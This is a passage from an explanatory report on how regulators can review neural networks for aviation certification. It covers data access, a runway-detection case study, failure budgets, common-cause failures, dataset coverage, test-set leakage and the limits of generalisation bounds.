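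Reviewers of a neural network need to see its training data as well as its source code. Nabney and colleagues compare the training software to a compiler, which turns a programmer's source code into instructions for a machine. In this comparison, the weights are like the machine's instructions, and the data are effectively part of the program. A supplier who provides the weights but not the data therefore withholds the part that people can inspect.

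The reviewers of the runway network would need the following:

- They need the images and labels, including images that the applicant discarded. The IET warns that developers who remove odd-looking data can also remove rare cases or signs of an attack.
- They need the training records, including the random numbers that set the starting weights, so that they can repeat the training and see whether they get the same network.
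- They need the exact version that the applicant proposes to install. The nuclear task force requires the operator to make sure that the installed sensors are the same version as the one assessed.
- They need the failed tests and abandoned versions. Suppose the applicant trains 20 inadequate networks, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. A reviewer who sees only that one has no way to tell.
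- They need the power to run their own tests, on images that the developers have never seen and on altered or unexpected inputs.
- They need the power to refuse. The final decision belongs to the authority, but the reviewers must be able to send it a negative opinion, or decline to give any opinion if the applicant withholds evidence.

It is best to settle all this before the work starts, because an applicant who learns only at the end that reviewers want the discarded images may have deleted them. The nuclear task force wants the regulator and the operator to agree at the start of a project on what evidence the operator will produce, when, and what that evidence will contribute.

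Applicants have good reason to be cautious, since an attacker who knows a system's training data and weaknesses can exploit them. The IET therefore recommends strict confidentiality, with non-disclosure agreements where necessary. Reviewers can also work on the applicant's own computers. Access is harder to arrange when the applicant has built the runway network on top of another company's general image network, because the applicant may never have seen that company's data. The applicant could then offer compensating evidence, as the nuclear task force allows for sensors, but it would be hard to find a substitute for knowing which runways the original network was trained on.

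### The Aston and Lloyd's Register study

The 1997 study by Nabney and colleagues is an unusually concrete account of what reviewers find when they have access. The team wanted people trained to assess conventional software to be able to assess neural networks too, and assessors from Lloyd's Register took part in both of the study's trials. The study covered two common types of network, used to classify inputs or estimate quantities, and excluded hardware.

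Under the two-part guidelines, assessors checked that the developers had worked in a planned and controlled way, and that the network had passed its tests and met its specification. The researchers considered neither check sufficient alone, because a well-organised team can build a poor network and a network can pass its tests by luck. The guidelines did not prescribe particular methods, but they treated data as part of the program, to be controlled as carefully as any other project document.

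The first trial concerned Questar, a product of Oxford University and Oxford Instruments that doctors already used to help diagnose sleep disorders. It analysed recordings of the brain's electrical activity and scored how awake the patient was in each second. An expert working by hand gave one score for every 30 seconds of recording and took about an hour to score a full night, which Questar processed in ten seconds.

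The assessors praised the testing, in which the developers compared Questar with expert scoring on 7,200 test samples and also tried it under clinical conditions. The paper does not report how many patients the samples came from, which matters because thousands of samples from a few sleepers would be weak evidence of how well Questar works for other people.

The assessors also found several faults:

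- The developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project, when they already knew how well the network performed.
- They had not defined who would use the product and for what, and had consulted users without recording the results.
- Nobody had asked doctors how harmful each kind of mistake would be.
- The network's estimates of its own uncertainty were unreliable on new data.
- Questar tended to classify unfamiliar recordings as wakefulness, and nothing in the product checked for them. An unusual recording could therefore make a sleeping patient look awake.
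- Nobody knew how a different make of recorder would affect the results.

The second trial concerned an engine controller that Aston University was developing with a manufacturer. Engines of the time took their ignition timing and fuel injection settings from tables that engineers had filled in by experiment. The controller filled the many gaps in these tables by drawing straight lines between known values. The project aimed to fill them more smoothly with a neural network, but had so far shown only that this worked on part of the problem.

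The assessors thought the technical work was good for such an early stage. But the developers had not fully specified the required performance or ranked their goals, which included power, economy and low emissions. The ranking matters because it should determine the cost function, and therefore what the network learns. The early data analysis was scattered through notebooks, and the assessors had trouble tracing features of the design back to the specification. The developers had also assumed, without checking, that measurement errors were equally large under all conditions. If readings are less accurate at high speed, training gives the least accurate ones too much influence.

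Both teams had neglected documentation, specification and the testing of assumptions. Most of these faults can be found without reading the network's weights. An experienced software assessor would ask when the targets were set. It takes a statistician to question the assumption about measurement errors, and somebody who knows sleep clinics to think of the different recorders. The researchers say that assessors need a good understanding of neural networks.

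They concluded that reviewers could check a carefully developed network about as effectively as conventional software, but two trials are weak evidence for that. No second team repeated the assessments to see whether it would find the same faults, and nobody followed the products to see what the assessors had missed. The networks were also far simpler than one that interprets camera images. The second trial would not have met the strictest standard of independence, because Aston researchers were helping to assess an Aston project. Still, the study shows that reviewers can find serious faults in a network with methods they mostly already have, provided the developers give them access to their records.

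### Whether there are enough reviewers

A right to see the evidence is of little use to an authority without enough staff to read it. According to MedTech Dive, the medical device centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received 21,780 submissions in 2025, up from 20,727 in 2024. The centre had 2,260 employees in 2024, or one for about every nine submissions. It did not publish a staff total for 2025, but ProPublica reported in August 2025 that it had lost about 22 per cent of its workforce. If so, there were about 12 submissions per employee that year.

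This measure is rough because many employees do other work, some submissions take far longer than others, and most do not concern neural networks. But the trend for the whole agency is similar. MedTech Dive also reported that the FDA lost more than 4,400 people, about 21 per cent of its staff, between September 2024 and January 2026.

Al-Faruque reported in *Tarver* (2025) that Michelle Tarver, the director of the FDA centre, expected it to meet the performance goals it had agreed with industry. The centre wrote in its annual report for 2025 that the year's changes had required it to "adjust our pace and focus our efforts". Both statements may be true, but the agreed goals mostly concern how quickly the centre decides, and an authority can meet a deadline by looking less closely. A review like the one of Questar, in which somebody asks about makes of recorder, is easy to cut short without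 anyone noticing.

A shortage of experts can also make reviews less independent. The inspector general found that FAA engineers overseeing Boeing struggled to balance their own certification work with supervising the company's. An authority in that position is likely to delegate more and check less. It could hire outside reviewers, but many people who understand neural networks work for companies that build them, and some would have to decline because of a conflict of interest.

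### Language models as assistants

Reviewers spend much of their time reading. A safety case is the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the one for an air traffic control system ran to more than 500 pages and cited nearly 400 other documents. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could share the work. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed four short assurance cases (three about safety and one about security) for clarity, correct form, completeness and weak arguments. The researchers varied the instructions and repeated every request five times, which produced 960 reviews.

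Some findings were useful. In the case for a painkiller pump, DeepSeek-R1 identified that the developers claimed to have dealt with overdoses but offered no evidence, and it suggested what evidence to add. Step-by-step instructions made the reviews much more informative. But all four models sometimes made things up, such as references to parts of the argument that did not exist, and they missed duplicate labels that they had been instructed to list.

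The models also disagreed about how good the cases were. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is no better than chance. An applicant's score would therefore have depended heavily on which model the reviewer used.

The researchers concluded that people still had to check and refine the reviews. One researcher rated all 960 reviews without an answer key, so the study cannot show how many real faults the models missed. Much stronger models have appeared since and probably make fewer of these mistakes, but someone would still have to measure how many they make on cases with known faults.

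Reviewers who use such a tool must also decide whether it needs *qualification*, which means evidence that the tool is reliable enough for its task. Under a test EASA proposes for tools used by approved aviation organisations, a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. It does need qualification if they rely on the output without such checks in work that affects safety, and the amount of evidence should match the risk.

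The same test would suit reviewers, but it is easy to misapply. Suppose a language model flags 30 weak points in the safety case for the runway network, and a reviewer checks all 30. The reviewer has verified what the model flagged but not what it did not flag. If the reviewer skips the other 470 pages because the model flagged nothing there, the review relies on the model having missed nothing on those pages, and the model needs qualification. Reading those pages anyway removes that need but uses up most of the time saved. If the applicant used a language model to write the safety case, the reviewers should avoid using the same one, because it could easily miss the same gap twice.

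## Defining the function, its operating conditions and its allowed failure rate

A function defined only as "find the runway" is too vague to review. A reviewer needs to know who will use the network's output, under what conditions, what counts as a failure and how many failures are acceptable. The applicant should decide these things before training the network, because they determine which images to collect and what the tests have to measure.

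Daedalean's landing system is a useful case. It was the main example in the company's first joint project with EASA, according to Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. The FAA then studied the system, and FAA staff flew with it in Florida. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) described its function, its limits and the ways it could fail in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. Daedalean produced that report for the FAA, so it shows what an applicant might propose, which may differ from what the FAA would accept.

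### The function and its users

The system's camera takes six images a second. One network finds the runway in each image, and a second examines a close-up of the runway and estimates features such as the angle between its edges. Ordinary software then looks up the runway's real width in a database, calculates the aircraft's position and smooths the result over successive images.

Balduzzi and colleagues consider displaying the guidance to a pilot, who can also see the runway through the window, and using it to steer an aircraft with no human involved. The networks could be identical, but an error that a pilot would notice and correct could make the automated aircraft crash. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more advanced automation for a later edition.

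The hypothetical runway network will only assist the pilot. Its intended function might be to show the pilot of a light aircraft how far the aircraft is above, below or to one side of the correct path to a runway the pilot has selected. This wording identifies the user and leaves the choice of runway to the pilot.

The applicant also has to list what the system is not for. Daedalean excluded the last stretch before touchdown, the circuit that aircraft fly around an airfield before lining up, the choice between parallel runways, and approaches without engine power. On two test approaches to Vero Beach, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the right one. Its estimates were so uncertain that it gave no guidance, which was the safe outcome.

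Exclusions matter most where people will be tempted to ignore them. A pilot whose engine has stopped will want any help reaching a runway, so a sentence in the manual excluding engine failure may not keep the pilot from using the display. The reviewer should ask whether the display switches itself off when the engine fails and, if it doesn't, what happens to a pilot who follows it.

### Operating conditions with measurable limits

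Two pilots may disagree about whether the weather is good, but they can check a visibility report against a limit of 4 kilometres. The table lists the main limits that Balduzzi and colleagues set and ways the aircraft or its pilot could tell that a limit had been passed.

| Condition | Limit | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the runway | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles | Satellite navigation and a runway database |
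| Height above the ground | 100 to 2,300 feet | Satellite navigation and a runway database |
| Angle of the approach | 2.5 to 8 degrees | Calculation from distance and height |
| Roll of the aircraft | Up to 30 degrees | Motion sensors |
| Height of the sun | More than 5 degrees above the horizon | Clock and position |
| Visibility | At least 4 kilometres | Pilot's judgement or an airfield report |
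| Runway | Hard, marked, fairly well maintained and in the database | Database for the surface, pilot's eyes for the markings |

A computer can easily check most of these conditions, but visibility and the state of the runway are harder to check. Balduzzi and colleagues propose measuring the brightness, contrast and sharpness of each image instead. One sample requirement is that the network must identify runways in images with a brightness between 30 and 140. Limits like this are precise, but they are only rough substitutes for the conditions that matter to a pilot, since an image of a runway under standing water might fall within all three limits.

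The limits also determine what data the developers need. If the system must work at 2 nautical miles, for instance, the images must include runways that far away. Cima and colleagues say that performance can be guaranteed only if those data match what the camera encounters in flight.

### From hazard to requirement

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* that studying a network in isolation is not enough, and that engineers have to connect properties such as accuracy to the hazards of the whole aircraft. Their example is a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft's nose on the runway's centre line after touchdown.

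The reasoning for the runway network starts with an accident in which the aircraft hits the ground short of the runway. This could happen if the aircraft is too low, the display shows it on the correct path and the pilot believes the display. For the accident to occur, the guidance must be wrong and the pilot must receive no warning.

Engineers then look for causes, often with a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces a failure back to the events that could produce it. In the fault tree by Balduzzi and colleagues, the causes of wrong guidance include locking on to the wrong runway, locking on to something that is not a runway, and having the wrong runway width in the database. Milder versions of two of these occurred in the Florida tests. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river whose two bridges looked like the ends of a runway. On one approach, a slightly wrong width in the database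 made it underestimate the aircraft's distance and height.

Next, engineers grade how much harm each failure could do. Balduzzi and colleagues use four grades, which run from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic:

| Failure | With a pilot | Without a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance stops, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance stops, without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance is wrong, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
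| Guidance is wrong, without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| The system stops monitoring itself | Major | Catastrophic |

Wrong guidance without a warning is the worst guidance failure in both columns, so the requirement should focus on it. With a pilot, its severity is only major because the aircraft flies in daylight and clear weather, when the pilot can see that something is wrong. If the applicant later wants to allow night landings, the engineers must reassess the severity, even if the network performs just as well in the dark.

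The applicant still has to define what counts as wrong guidance. Suppose, for illustration, that guidance is wrong if it misstates the approach angle by more than half a degree for two seconds or longer. One nautical mile from the runway, half a degree corresponds to about 53 feet of height. Pilots might argue for a stricter limit, but whatever limit the applicant sets, two people who examine the same recorded landing should agree on whether the guidance failed.

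### The failure budget

A *failure budget* is the highest failure rate allowed for one part of a system if the whole system is to meet its safety target. The applicant works backwards from that target to find the network's budget. The figures here are illustrative.

Suppose undetected wrong guidance may occur at most once per million landings. The aircraft also carries an independent check, which compares the network's output with other information and withdraws the guidance if they disagree. The check misses 1 in 1,000 wrong outputs. Undetected wrong guidance requires the network to fail and the check to miss the failure, so

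P(undetected wrong guidance) = P(network fails) × P(check misses, given that the network has failed).

The left side may be at most 1 in 1,000,000 and the last term is 1 in 1,000, so the network is allowed to fail at most once per 1,000 landings.

That target is far easier to meet than one in a million, which is the main reason to add a check. But the check has to act in time. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020), reporting in *AFE 87* on a project that included aircraft makers, the FAA and NASA, concluded that a simple monitor could keep a machine-learning system adequately safe if it could detect and intercept bad behaviour quickly enough. If the check withdraws the guidance only after the pilot has descended too far, the applicant should count that as a miss.

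This calculation gives the whole allowance to the network. A real calculation would reserve part of it for other causes that improving the network can't prevent, such as wrong widths in the database. If those causes used up half the allowance, the network could fail at most once per 2,000 landings.

### When the network and its check fail together

Engineers can easily overlook the words "given that the network has failed" and put the check's miss rate from ordinary conditions into the formula. The result is right only if the check works equally well on the landings where the network fails.

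Fog could break that assumption. Suppose it blurs the runway for the network and also degrades the check, which now misses 1 in 10 wrong outputs. To keep undetected wrong guidance to one per million landings in fog, the network may fail only once per 100,000 such landings, an allowed failure rate 100 times lower than before. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one event, here fog, makes several parts fail that should protect against one another's failures.

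A visibility limit of 4 kilometres excludes fog, but a pilot may still encounter it, for instance when fog covers the runway but the air around the aircraft is clear. The applicant could try to show that the network meets the stricter budget, but this would take many more test landings. It may be easier to add a check unaffected by fog, or a reliable way to withdraw the guidance when fog appears.

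Average failure rates can hide how often the network and its check fail together. Suppose 1 landing in 100 takes place in fog, and fog raises the network's failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and the check's miss rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Averaged over all landings, the network fails on 0.109 per cent and the check would miss 0.199 per cent of errors. Multiplying these averages gives about 2 undetected failures per million landings. Calculating the failures separately for clear and foggy landings and adding them gives about 11, of which about 10 occur in fog, where both rates are high.

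Adding more copies of a similar part may not help much. Daedalean's second network consists of four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. Strong disagreement among them suggests that an image is unfamiliar. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that developers must justify the assumption that the four do not fail in the same way. If none of them was trained on images of a flooded runway, they might all make the same mistake and agree with one another. Paul and colleagues propose a system with cameras on the nose and both wings. This protects against a dirty lens, but fog would obscure the view from all three cameras.

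Shared instruments can also cause several parts to fail together. One reason for studying Daedalean's system was its possible use as a backup when satellite navigation fails. But Balduzzi and colleagues suggest using satellite navigation and motion sensors to check that the aircraft is within its operating limits. Jamming the satellite signal could therefore weaken that check just when the pilot needs the backup. A reviewer can look for such dependencies by listing the power supply, sensors, data and weather conditions each part relies on, and marking any that appear more than once.

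### Images, landings and flight hours

If the runway network is right in 99.9 per cent of images, how its errors are spread across landings determines whether it meets the limit of one failure per 1,000 landings.

Between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, a light aircraft flying at 75 knots spends about 80 seconds. At six images a second, that makes about 480 images per landing, or 480,000 in 1,000 landings. The network gets 480 of them wrong. With failure defined as wrong guidance for two seconds or longer, and ignoring the effect of smoothing, it takes 12 wrong images in a row to make a landing fail. The same accuracy could then mean very different things:

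- If the 480 errors are scattered singly, hardly any landing fails.
- If they all fall in one landing, one landing in 1,000 fails and the network just meets its budget.
- If they come in 40 bursts of 12, each in a different landing, 40 landings fail and the network exceeds its budget 40 times over.

A calculation by Balduzzi and colleagues shows how much the spread of misses matters. Their software drops a runway after the network misses it in a set number of consecutive images. They assume the network misses the runway in 10 per cent of images, independently each time. Over five minutes, the chance of dropping the runway is about 1.6 per cent if five misses in a row are enough, but about 1 in 6 million if it takes ten.

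But real errors tend to persist. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the errors of their second network typically remained correlated for about three seconds, or 18 images. They did not measure this for missed runways, but if misses also came in blocks of 18, the system would almost certainly lose the runway at some point in the five minutes. The true probability is probably between these extremes. Balduzzi and colleagues state that a complete assessment would have to include the correlations.

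Image accuracy also gives equal weight to errors of the same size, although their effects differ. Balduzzi and colleagues found that when the aircraft was lined up and within a kilometre of the runway, small errors in the network's output hardly changed the calculated distance and height. When the aircraft was far away and high up, a small error in one of the angles could change the calculated height considerably. They also decided against having the network locate only the runway's four corners, partly because a small error in one corner could cause a large error in height. A requirement in degrees or feet avoids this problem because it applies to the quantities the pilot relies on.

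Converting landings to flight hours is simpler:

failures per flight hour = failures per landing × landings per flight hour.

An applicant who quotes a failure rate per flight hour has to state how many landings that hour includes. One failure per million landings is about 0.7 per million flight hours for an owner whose flights last an hour and a half, but 6 per million flight hours at a flying school where students land six times an hour. The rate also depends on which hours are counted. Balduzzi and colleagues propose limiting false detections per flight hour "during landing phase". If only time on approach counts and each approach lasts 80 seconds, an hour contains 45 approaches, and the same failure rate becomes 45 per million hours.

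With these definitions, "find the runway" could become a testable requirement for the hypothetical network: it must cause wrong guidance on no more than one landing in 1,000, before any correction by the independent check. The limit would apply between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, on daylight approaches to paved, marked runways in the database, with visibility of at least 4 kilometres.

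### Mistakes to look for

Some operating conditions have no effect in flight because nothing detects when the aircraft leaves them. On the second test flight in Florida, the crew kept making approaches during and after sunset. The system continued to provide guidance with the sun below the 5-degree limit, though it picked up the runway later as the light faded. On the final landing it did not engage, although FAA pilots reported that they could still see the runway. Daedalean had switched off the component that detects unfamiliar inputs because it was unfinished. A reviewer can find this mistake by asking, for every limit, which sensor or person would detect a breach and what would happen next. If the applicant has no answer for a condition, either the network must work when that condition is not met or the applicant must add a way to detect the breach.

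Applicants may also write requirements after they know the results. One sign is a target just below the measured result, such as a requirement of 97.2 per cent for a network that scored 97.3. Another is a requirement dated after the first test. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend setting objectives in advance and keeping evidence that the measures and their targets stayed the same in all experiments. Their proposal for image quality would still need checking, because it allows developers to base the limits on the range of brightness or contrast in their own data. Such limits can be a reasonable way to keep a network to familiar conditions, but they may also exclude weather that pilots expect the system to handle. An applicant with a good reason to change a requirement should explain the reason and test the network again on new images.

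An average failure rate can hide a dangerous subgroup, even when the requirement was set first. A network that never fails on 95 per cent of landings but fails on 1 in 50 of the rest meets an allowed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 overall. If the remaining 5 per cent are all at small airfields with faded paint, a pilot based at one of them faces 20 times the allowed rate.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a large gap of this kind during development. Their second network estimates, among other quantities, the distance in the image from the near end of the runway to the point where its edges would meet. The median error was 1.6 pixels on held-out images of runways it had trained on, but 17.3 pixels on runways absent from the training data, and in the worst 5% of those images it exceeded 312 pixels. They concluded that the network had memorised some aspects of its training runways and needed more data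 or a simpler design. If most of the test images had come from familiar runways, a single overall median would have hidden the gap.

Reviewers should look for a single overall figure without a breakdown, or a breakdown that omits a group the hazard analysis would lead them to ask about. Balduzzi and colleagues, for example, left one runway out of a later table of errors because its errors were biased and would have distorted the next stage of the analysis. They disclosed the omission and suggested that the bias was likely caused by too little training data. Such an omission is acceptable in a research project, but in an application for approval, reviewers should ask to see that runway's results first. The failure budget should apply separately to each group of runways and each kind of weather that the operating conditions allow.

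## Checking the data and the training

Once the applicant has stated what the runway network must do and under what conditions, the reviewers can examine its training images. These images take the place of a written specification, so a gap in them is like a missing requirement. EASA lists the completeness and representativeness of data among the main challenges its guidance addresses.

MLEAP, a two-year research project that EASA managed, tried many ways of checking data and networks. According to EASA (2024), the partners were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes trials on three aviation systems: one that transcribes air traffic control radio, one that finds damage in photographs of aircraft, and one that helps drones avoid collisions.

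### Where the images came from

Reviewers start with a list of the flights that produced the images, with each flight's date, airfield, weather, aircraft and camera. They compare this list with the operating conditions and ask about every difference.

MLEAP's speech system made far more errors on recordings from a new source. It was trained on Airbus recordings, all from French airports. On test recordings from the same source, its word error rate was 11.43 per cent, close to its target of 10. On ATCO2, a public collection that includes Czech, Slovak, German and Australian speakers, the rate was 91.05 per cent. The MLEAP Consortium blames unfamiliar accents, unfamiliar names of airports and airlines, and differences in recording equipment that people often cannot hear. A larger network, trained on Czech recordings and then on Airbus's, had error rates of 14.76 per cent on the Airbus recordings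 and 29.85 per cent on ATCO2. The two systems differ in design, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on ATCO2 came from the wider data.

A new lens could affect the runway network, just as new recording equipment affected the speech system. Reviewers should therefore ask for images from the camera that the applicant will install.

### Representative or complete

A single dataset can rarely be both *representative* and *complete*. It is representative if each condition appears about as often as it does in use, and complete if it includes every condition that matters, including rare and dangerous ones.

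Suppose 1 landing in 1,000 is on a runway with standing water. A representative set of 10,000 landings contains about ten of these, which is too few to learn from, so the developers might add wet landings until they make up half the set. If the network fails on 1 per cent of wet landings and 0.01 per cent of dry ones, it fails on about 1 landing in 200 in this set, but in use it would fail on about 1 in 9,000. The applicant can correct the average by weighting each condition by its real frequency, but has to get those frequencies from another source, such as airfield weather records. The wet landings still need a separate figure, because their failure rate is ten times the limit of 1 in 1,000.

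The MLEAP Consortium found a similar conflict in the speech recordings. Women spoke in 25.3 per cent of them but make up only 4.9 per cent of pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians worldwide, so the consortium judged the data unrepresentative. Women spoke in 5.6 per cent of the pilots' recordings, which is close to their share of the profession, about 5 per cent. They spoke in 49.5 per cent of the controllers' recordings, although only about 20 per cent of controllers are women. This surplus makes the data more complete, because it gives the system more examples of women's voices, which would otherwise be rare.

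Someone with knowledge of the field also has to decide which conditions matter. For the collision-avoidance data, the MLEAP researchers classed any distance over 2,000 feet as "safe", which covered almost 95 per cent of the examples. But two aircraft approaching head-on at the highest speed in the data, 1,200 feet per second each, would cover 2,000 feet in less than a second. The researchers recognised that their classes were wrong, but instead of redrawing them to fit the data, they argued that experts should define the classes from their knowledge of the application before looking at the data.

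### Covering combinations of conditions

Conditions can be harmless separately and dangerous together. Suppose the applicant lists five factors with four values each:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Sun | High, low ahead, low behind, hidden by cloud |
| Runway surface | Dry, damp, standing water, patched |
| Markings | Fresh, worn, faded by sunlight, partly covered by rubber |
| Surroundings | Grass, forest, buildings, water |
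| Aircraft's position | Too high, too low, too far left, too far right |

Five factors with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Collecting images of all of them would be expensive, so engineers often settle for *pairwise coverage*, in which every pair of values from different factors appears together in at least one image. Five factors form 10 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 160 in total. Each image covers 10 of these, one for each pair of factors, so at least 16 images are needed, and a carefully chosen set of 16 is enough.

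The 16 images can miss a failure that depends on three values at once. Suppose the network copes with any two of low sun ahead, standing water and worn markings, but fails when all three occur together because glare off the water hides the faint paint. The images contain only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values, so a set chosen without this danger in mind would have a three in four chance of leaving it out. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 64 images. Even then, one image of each combination gives almost no information about how often the network fails there, and no arrangement covers a factor that nobody listed, such as a dirty lens.

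MLEAP used software to search the speech recordings for scarce combinations of speaker traits. It did not flag women or Italian speakers as scarce on their own, but women with Italian, Portuguese or Chinese accents were among the scarcest pairs. This search requires each recording to be labelled with details such as the speaker's sex and accent. The aircraft photographs came with few details, so the researchers did not run the search on them.

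### Labels

Reviewers can check labels by giving a sample of images to new labellers who do not see the original labels. If two careful people typically place the same runway corner 3 pixels apart, the labels give little support for an applicant's claim of a 1-pixel average error. The sample should include many images of distant runways, which may be only a few pixels wide.

Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out over many images, but consistent ones do not. New labellers who follow the same faulty instructions will repeat a consistent mistake, so a pilot or airfield specialist should read the instructions too.

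Software can help find suspicious labels by looking for images where the network predicts a different label with high confidence. In the MLEAP trial, a tool called Cleanlab flagged three photographs of aircraft damage, but people who checked them found the original label better each time. The trial was a poor test of the tool because the network had already trained on those photographs.

Cleanlab was more useful for simple faults. Among 3,659 training photographs for finding dents, it flagged 284 as blurred and 143 as near-duplicates. A reviewer should not automatically ask for the blurred ones to be removed, because if the camera shakes in flight, removing them makes the data less like real use.

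### Simulated and altered images

Developers often simulate scenes that are rare or too dangerous to film. The National Academies warn of a shift between simulation and reality, since a network may rely on details the simulator gets wrong. Reviewers can measure the shift by asking the applicant to recreate some real approaches in the simulator and comparing the network's errors on the two versions. The applicant should also report results separately for real and simulated images.

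A cheaper method is *augmentation*, adding altered copies of real images, such as rotated, blurred or brightened ones. MLEAP had only 28 training photographs of lightning damage, so the researchers made 20 altered copies of each. A plot of the enlarged dataset suggested much better coverage, but a network trained on it scored 39.9 per cent for finding damage, down from 54.5 per cent. The test used only six photographs, so the size of the fall is very uncertain, but the result is a reason to distrust any measure of coverage that nobody has compared with a trained network's results.

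### When the test images are too familiar

*Leakage* occurs when information from the test images reaches the network during training, so that the test partly measures what the network has memorised. Identical images in the training and test sets cause leakage, and near-copies can too. At 75 knots and six images a second, a light aircraft moves only about 6.4 metres between images. If developers randomly assign 80 per cent of the images to training, about 96 per cent of the test images will have an immediate neighbour in the training set. Assigning whole runways to one set or the other is much safer.

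Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, documented this problem in NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for networks that plan a car's path. They found that 89.6 per cent of the test scenes were within 4 metres of a training scene. Redividing the data by area cut this overlap to 0.2 per cent. They trained the same designs on both the original and the new division, and compared them on 7,941 scenes that neither version had trained on. The table gives driving scores out of 100.

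| Network | Trained on original division | Trained on division by area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP receives only the car's own motion and cannot recognise a place, so its drop in score suggests how much of the drop came from changing the training data alone. The other three dropped further. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Networks trained on the original division also drew roads that were not visible to any camera. The average scores understate the danger, because the share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent.

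Comparing the usual published scores would have hidden much of this. When Poh and colleagues scored each version on its own division's test set, Latent TransFuser lost only 0.3 points and Ego-MLP gained 2.3, probably because the two test sets had different mixes of cities.

Other researchers had doubted that memory explained such scores. They removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and found no drop, but their test included artificially redrawn scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so memory did not cause all of the roughly 11-point drop.

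A split between training and test data can be fair for one task but leak answers for another. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) explains that two popular driving datasets keep each recorded sequence within one set but allow the same place to appear in several. Their makers intended them mainly for detecting and predicting moving objects. Roads don't move, so a network that draws road maps can memorize the answers for places in its training data. The same risk applies to networks that detect runways, which are also fixed in place.

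A reviewer can look for leakage by plotting the network's errors against the distance to the nearest training image. If errors rise sharply with that distance, the headline score overstates the network's accuracy in unfamiliar places. Daedalean's network, for example, made much larger errors on unfamiliar runways.

### Whether more data would help

A *learning curve* shows how a network's accuracy on held-out images changes as developers train it on more data. The National Academies note that these curves often follow regular patterns, so developers can use them to estimate how much data they need to reach a target accuracy.

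Suppose the runway network's error rate halves each time the training data quadruple, from 8 per cent with 10,000 images to 4 per cent with 40,000 and 2 per cent with 160,000. If that continues, reaching 0.5 per cent will take about 2.6 million images. If the rates were instead 8, 5 and 4.9 per cent, more images of the same kind would hardly help. The applicant would have to look for another cause of the errors, such as inconsistent labels, a poor camera or an unsuitable network.

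The curve is informative only if the added data contain something new. The MLEAP Consortium trained a network on up to a million small pictures of clothing, of which 60,000 were originals and the rest altered copies. The error fell until there were about 100,000 pictures and then rose. The consortium attributes the rise to the copies outnumbering the originals, so that the training set no longer resembled the test set. For the runway network, a curve against the number of runways would be more useful than one against the number of images.

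Trying another network can also show whether data are the problem. On the photographs of dents, a newer design raised MLEAP's score from 64.4 to 89.2 per cent, which means much of the shortfall had not come from the data. On lightning damage, the same design found only 5 of 13 strikes, most likely because there were too few training photographs (28).

### Repeating the training

When reviewers repeat the training from the applicant's records, the weights may differ slightly from the originals because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The applicant should therefore state in advance how large a difference is acceptable. A larger difference suggests that the records omit something, such as a batch of images added late.

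The reviewers should then repeat the training with different random seeds, in case the first result was partly luck. They should also ask how the developers chose the final version, because choosing the one that scored best on the test images is another form of leakage.

### What theory can guarantee

A *generalisation bound* is a limit on how much worse a network will do, on average, on new data than on its training data. It holds with a stated probability, usually assuming that the new data come from the same source as the training data. A tight bound would be valuable to a reviewer, but most of MLEAP's were too loose to use. For networks that classified the clothing pictures, the measured gap in the cost function was at most 0.4, while the bounds for one of these networks ranged from 1.6 to 14.4.

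The researchers then cut that network from 8.3 million adjustable numbers to about 425,000, which lowered one bound from 14.4 to 0.8. Even this guaranteed only that the network would assign the right answer an average probability of about 37 per cent. The smaller network was 89 per cent accurate in tests, compared with 91 per cent for the larger one. The bounds gave no useful guarantee for the speech and damage networks.

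The project also studied *robustness*, which means that a network keeps performing well when its inputs change or deteriorate. The MLEAP Consortium's summary volume, *MLEAP Final Report*, states that mathematical methods can usually prove robustness only close to particular inputs. Statistical tests can sample a wider range but need the right data, and expert judgement of trials gives less confidence. The consortium recommends combining these methods.

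Any single method can give misleading results. When the researchers examined which neurons responded to three test photographs of lightning damage, they took the pattern as evidence that the network had learned a robust representation, but the network found only 7 of the 11 strikes in those photographs. The consortium concluded that no method is sufficient alone. As a first step, it suggests requiring applicants to document how they ensured that their data were complete and representative, and having experts judge whether the justification is good enough.

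### A separate team with its own data

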